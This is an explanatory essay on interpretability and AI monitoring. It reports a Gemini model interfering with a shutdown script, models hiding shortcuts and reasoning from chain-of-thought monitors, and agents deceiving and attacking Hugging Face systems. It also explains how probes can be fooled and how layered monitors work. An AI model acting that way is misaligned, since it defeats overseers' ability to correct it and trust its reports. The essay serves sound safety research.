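A white-box method also has to do better than methods that take almost no effort. DeepMind's study of shutdown is the clearest example. Gemini had ten easy maths problems to solve and a warning that a script would shut it down. It sometimes interfered with the script so it could continue, even when its instructions said to allow the shutdown. This looked like an early case of an AI system protecting itself from being switched off, which safety researchers have long worried about.

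Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan started with the simplest method available, which was to read the model's written reasoning. The model wrote that it had to do ten problems and couldn't do them if it was shut down. In some runs it wrote that the situation was odd and the problems very easy, so getting round the script was perhaps the real task. Neither line of reasoning involved a wish to survive. The model seemed confused about which of its two instructions mattered more.

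Written reasoning can be misleading, so the team tested this idea by changing the prompt. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | If the model is protecting itself | If the model is trying to finish its task | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would interrupt the task | Resists | Resists | Sometimes resisted |
| The prompt says that allowing shutdown matters more than the task | Resists | Complies | Complied |
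| Another model will take over and finish the task | Resists | Complies | Complied |
| The model will be deleted and replaced once it has finished | Resists | Complies | Complied |

Resistance fell to zero when the team removed the conflict between the instructions. The last row is the most informative, because deletion threatens the model much more than a pause does, yet it doesn't interfere with the maths. The team ended the project there without using any white-box tool. Nanda had suspected that the danger might be real, but his manager had correctly expected a boring explanation.

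The hypothesis came from the model's written reasoning, but researchers tested it by changing the prompts, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that reasoning being honest. An attribution graph would probably have added little. Researchers can probably answer many questions about a model's behaviour this way, because they can rerun the model as often as they like with one sentence changed. The approach would work less well if the model's writing left out the reasons for its behaviour, or if the behaviour depended on something nobody thought to vary.

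### Written reasoning is getting less informative

Nanda called the ability to read a model's thoughts in English extraordinarily convenient but "very fragile". Those written thoughts have also never been a complete record of how a model reaches its answer. In a study he took part in, researchers asked models whether magnesium or aluminium has the larger atomic number, then asked again with the elements in the opposite order. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers. Each time, they supported the answer with selected facts or arguments in their written reasoning and never mentioned that the order had made a difference.

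Nanda thinks this is too strict a test. He argues that safety depends less on whether every written step reflects what happened inside the model than on whether the model could sabotage a project or plan an escape without writing about it. Those are hard tasks, and models have needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, but the worry is that they need to do so less and less.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses two indirect measures of monitorability. One is how well a model reasons without writing anything down, since a model that does this well can solve a problem without revealing how. The other is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, since a model with good control could leave out the incriminating parts. Models that were better at predicting text before any further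 training also reasoned better without writing, as did models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control.

Pachocki and colleagues describe both measures as imperfect, and a model that can hide its reasoning won't necessarily do so. But the causes they identify are ordinary parts of improving a model, and they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI has relied on such monitoring in its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. The result is more credible because it is uncomfortable for the company to publish.

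Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic is worried about Claude Mythos 5.2 solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Developers can also damage written reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone judging the run by the model's reasoning. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

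### Why companies want internal tools anyway

The published investigations of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show how much investigators still depend on text. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) relied on about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files posted by the agents, and found small-scale spoofing in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reconstructed the agents' actions in its own technical report, and neither report contains the word "interpretability", according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026).

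In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) at METR takes some comfort from recent incidents because the agents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in system logs. In one case Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes. But Rein advises developers to treat everything an agent writes as untrusted input, since an agent that can tamper with the record can also mislead whoever reads it. Activations are attractive as evidence because a model doesn't write them for a reader.

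OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring of its own agents. The layers above them are, in order, a model that reviews the agents' work, an agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation, and people. Google and Anthropic use the same division of labour against misuse by customers.

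A tool that reads model internals can be worth adding even if it isn't very accurate, as long as it catches some of what existing monitors miss. For example, a transcript monitor might miss 20 of every 100 dangerous runs, and a probe might miss 40. If their errors are independent, only 8 will get past both. If the probe misses every run that the transcript monitor misses, adding it catches no additional runs. Nanda makes this argument for using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, and that standard is much easier to meet than understanding the model.

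In a passage that Henry quotes, OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. The incident is therefore better evidence that OpenAI should have switched on a black-box tool than that it needed a white-box one.

Probes can also be fooled. Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate for harmful cases to zero, although they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training. A developer has both, and if it used a probe's score to train a model, it could repeat Google's accident inside the model by teaching it to produce activations that the probe doesn't flag.

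### Two laboratories change their aims

DeepMind's team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025, in large part because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features. Its members later wrote that after the first six months they hadn't learned much about whether the method could make any activation interpretable. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error helped. The team learned far more from practical tests such as the one on harmful intent.

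Their new procedure starts from a goal that bears directly on whether advanced AI goes well, which they call a North Star. They then choose a proxy task, on which they can measure success today and on which success would convince them that they had moved towards the goal. For example, if the goal is reliable safety tests for models that recognise when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to stop one model from recognising one set of tests. They try the simplest method first and move to more complicated ones only if it fails. They say that this no longer counts as mechanistic interpretability, and that the label is unimportant.

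A few months earlier, Nanda told Wiblin that he had changed his mind about the field. He had once seen a low chance of it being an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance of it being a medium-sized one. He no longer expected anyone to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level systems. He thought that identifying most of a model's concepts most of the time would still help if developers combined it with other safeguards.

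Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026, and gave more weight to need. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He cites the decline in written reasoning and a run of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating these incidents often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its transcript may not show. The team also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was making good progress in turning activations into text.

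The two teams made their announcements a year apart and had different experiences, but they reached similar conclusions. Their agreement is meaningful evidence because both had spent years on the more ambitious programme and had good reason to want it to work. It doesn't show that the programme is impossible, and DeepMind's team says that more ambitious goals might succeed with more time and that such work should continue elsewhere.

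### The case for complete understanding

The best argument for continuing is that partial understanding can fail where people need it most, in detecting deception. As Wiblin put it to Nanda in the interview, even if researchers understood 90 per cent of what goes on in a model, which is probably more than they ever will, deception could be in the other 10 per cent. A monitor can look for the signs of deception seen in earlier models, but a new model might deceive in a new way.

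According to *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, someone with a full account of a model's algorithm could predict its behaviour in untested situations, change its goals without side effects, and audit it with high confidence. Further work on probes won't make this possible, because a probe finds only what its training examples cover. Although Orgad and colleagues emphasise practical results, they agree that developers can't fully establish what a model is optimising for without interpretability.

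Nanda replies that no field of safety offers this sort of confidence, and that people shouldn't expect interpretability to be the exception. He wants a tool that finds deceptive models with medium reliability, and wants to make it as reliable as possible. He is surely right for a company that will release a model next month whatever happens, but his reply is weaker as advice to the whole field, since somebody has to work on stronger assurances if later systems will need them.

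Cammarata gives a reason to think the ambitious programme was abandoned too soon. He argues that researchers wrongly assumed networks were tangled and spent years building second networks to approximate an untangled version, often ignoring the original. If a network's own neurons are readable, researchers can return to ordinary science by watching data flow through the neurons and circuits, proposing explanations and testing them by experiment. The disappointing results with sparse autoencoders would then count against that method but not against the goal of understanding model internals. He describes his retrained image classifier as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

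The argument is attractive but rests on language-model audits that Cammarata himself calls preliminary. Readable neurons would also not be enough, because inneratom-ai counted far too many neurons active on each token for anyone to follow.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks pursuing mechanistic interpretability was a mistake. Replying to DeepMind's announcement, he wrote that the outcome was entirely foreseeable and that he had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety because he doubted it would work. He blamed the field's long devotion to it partly on a habit of deferring to admired individuals. He argues that a large neural network is a complex system, like a brain or the weather, and that nobody can compress it into a mechanism small enough for a person to understand. He would rather study and control high-level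 representations directly.

Researchers answer the comparison with brains by pointing out that anyone with a model's weights can repeatedly rerun the model in exactly the same state with one neuron changed, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain. Nanda describes the field as the biology of AI, and biologists have learned to cure diseases without a complete account of a cell. But anyone who defends the study of mechanisms this way gives up on completeness, and so accepts Hendrycks's main point. The approach he recommends is also close to current practice, since steering vectors and probes, the tools that developers have found easiest to use, both work with high-level representations.

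### Whether practical goals crowd out discovery

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised the kind of reasoning behind DeepMind's pivot, in which researchers ask how a project will lead to impact, where their team has a comparative advantage, and whether the work will produce benefits within ten years. He argued that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can say in advance what they will be good for. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had come up with the theory, and considering only plans that would work within a decade.

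Ngo complained more broadly that a generation of safety researchers had settled for small reductions in risk and no longer pursued work that could solve the problem. He saw pragmatic interpretability as another example of this shift, though a more principled one than most.

One reply to Ngo was that many people sincerely believe small steps can reduce the risk a lot, and that nearly all progress happens this way. Another was that curiosity isn't reliably good, since it also drove much of the research that made AI dangerous. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning took off when the field set this aim aside to pursue higher scores on measurable tasks. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a theory to events after the fact.

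DeepMind's procedure allows more curiosity-driven research than Ngo's criticism implies. Researchers can pursue exploratory projects if they periodically check what they have learned against a proxy task. The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports such checks, because the researchers had followed a promising idea for months while measuring the wrong thing. Darwin had finches and fossils that could have proved him wrong, but an explanation of a neural network can go on looking convincing indefinitely if nobody tests it.

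The harder part of Ngo's objection concerns timing. A proxy task has to be measurable on today's models, so it favours ideas that already work a little. A general theory of how networks represent goals might score zero on any such task until it was nearly finished. Such a theory may come too late to matter if advanced systems are only a year or two away, but neglecting it could be a serious mistake if they are decades away. Researchers therefore disagree about interpretability partly because they disagree about how soon advanced systems will arrive.

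### Whether AI agents can do the work

Automation might make the ambitious programme feasible. Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million MLP neurons. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 190 working years to describe them all, and more time to trace the connections between them. AI agents can do this work in parallel, and they already write neuron descriptions, label attribution graphs and run audits. Cammarata's plan for the direct study of networks assumes experiments "at agentic scale".

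The difficulty is checking the descriptions. If agents described all 2.3 million neurons and got 95 per cent right, about 115,000 descriptions would be wrong, and nobody would know which. That would be acceptable for exploration, but not for an audit meant to find one dangerous mechanism.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how well agents do this kind of task, although they were reading transcripts, not activations. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of it to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to side with the agents they were investigating. For example, one did not make clear in its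 write-up that submitting malicious code under an innocent description was deceptive.

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that without the agents, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Both points probably apply to interpretability. Another worry is that the main model they used for analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

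A developer could reduce that risk by using an older and weaker model that it has more reason to trust. In a November 2026 post, *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones. tsogt appeals to the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different models come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. If this is right, a weaker model should be able to interpret much of what is inside a stronger one. But the concepts that an auditor most needs to know about may be those that only the stronger model has, and the similarity would not extend to them.

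Interpretability has an advantage over reading transcripts because software can test many of its claims, such as whether a neuron's description predicts where it fires. Agents could run millions of such tests without human involvement. But they would also learn to satisfy whatever test they were given, and current measures such as faithfulness sometimes give the worse of two circuits a higher score. If agents will soon do most of the work, researchers gain much more by building tests that a wrong explanation can't pass than by describing neurons by hand.
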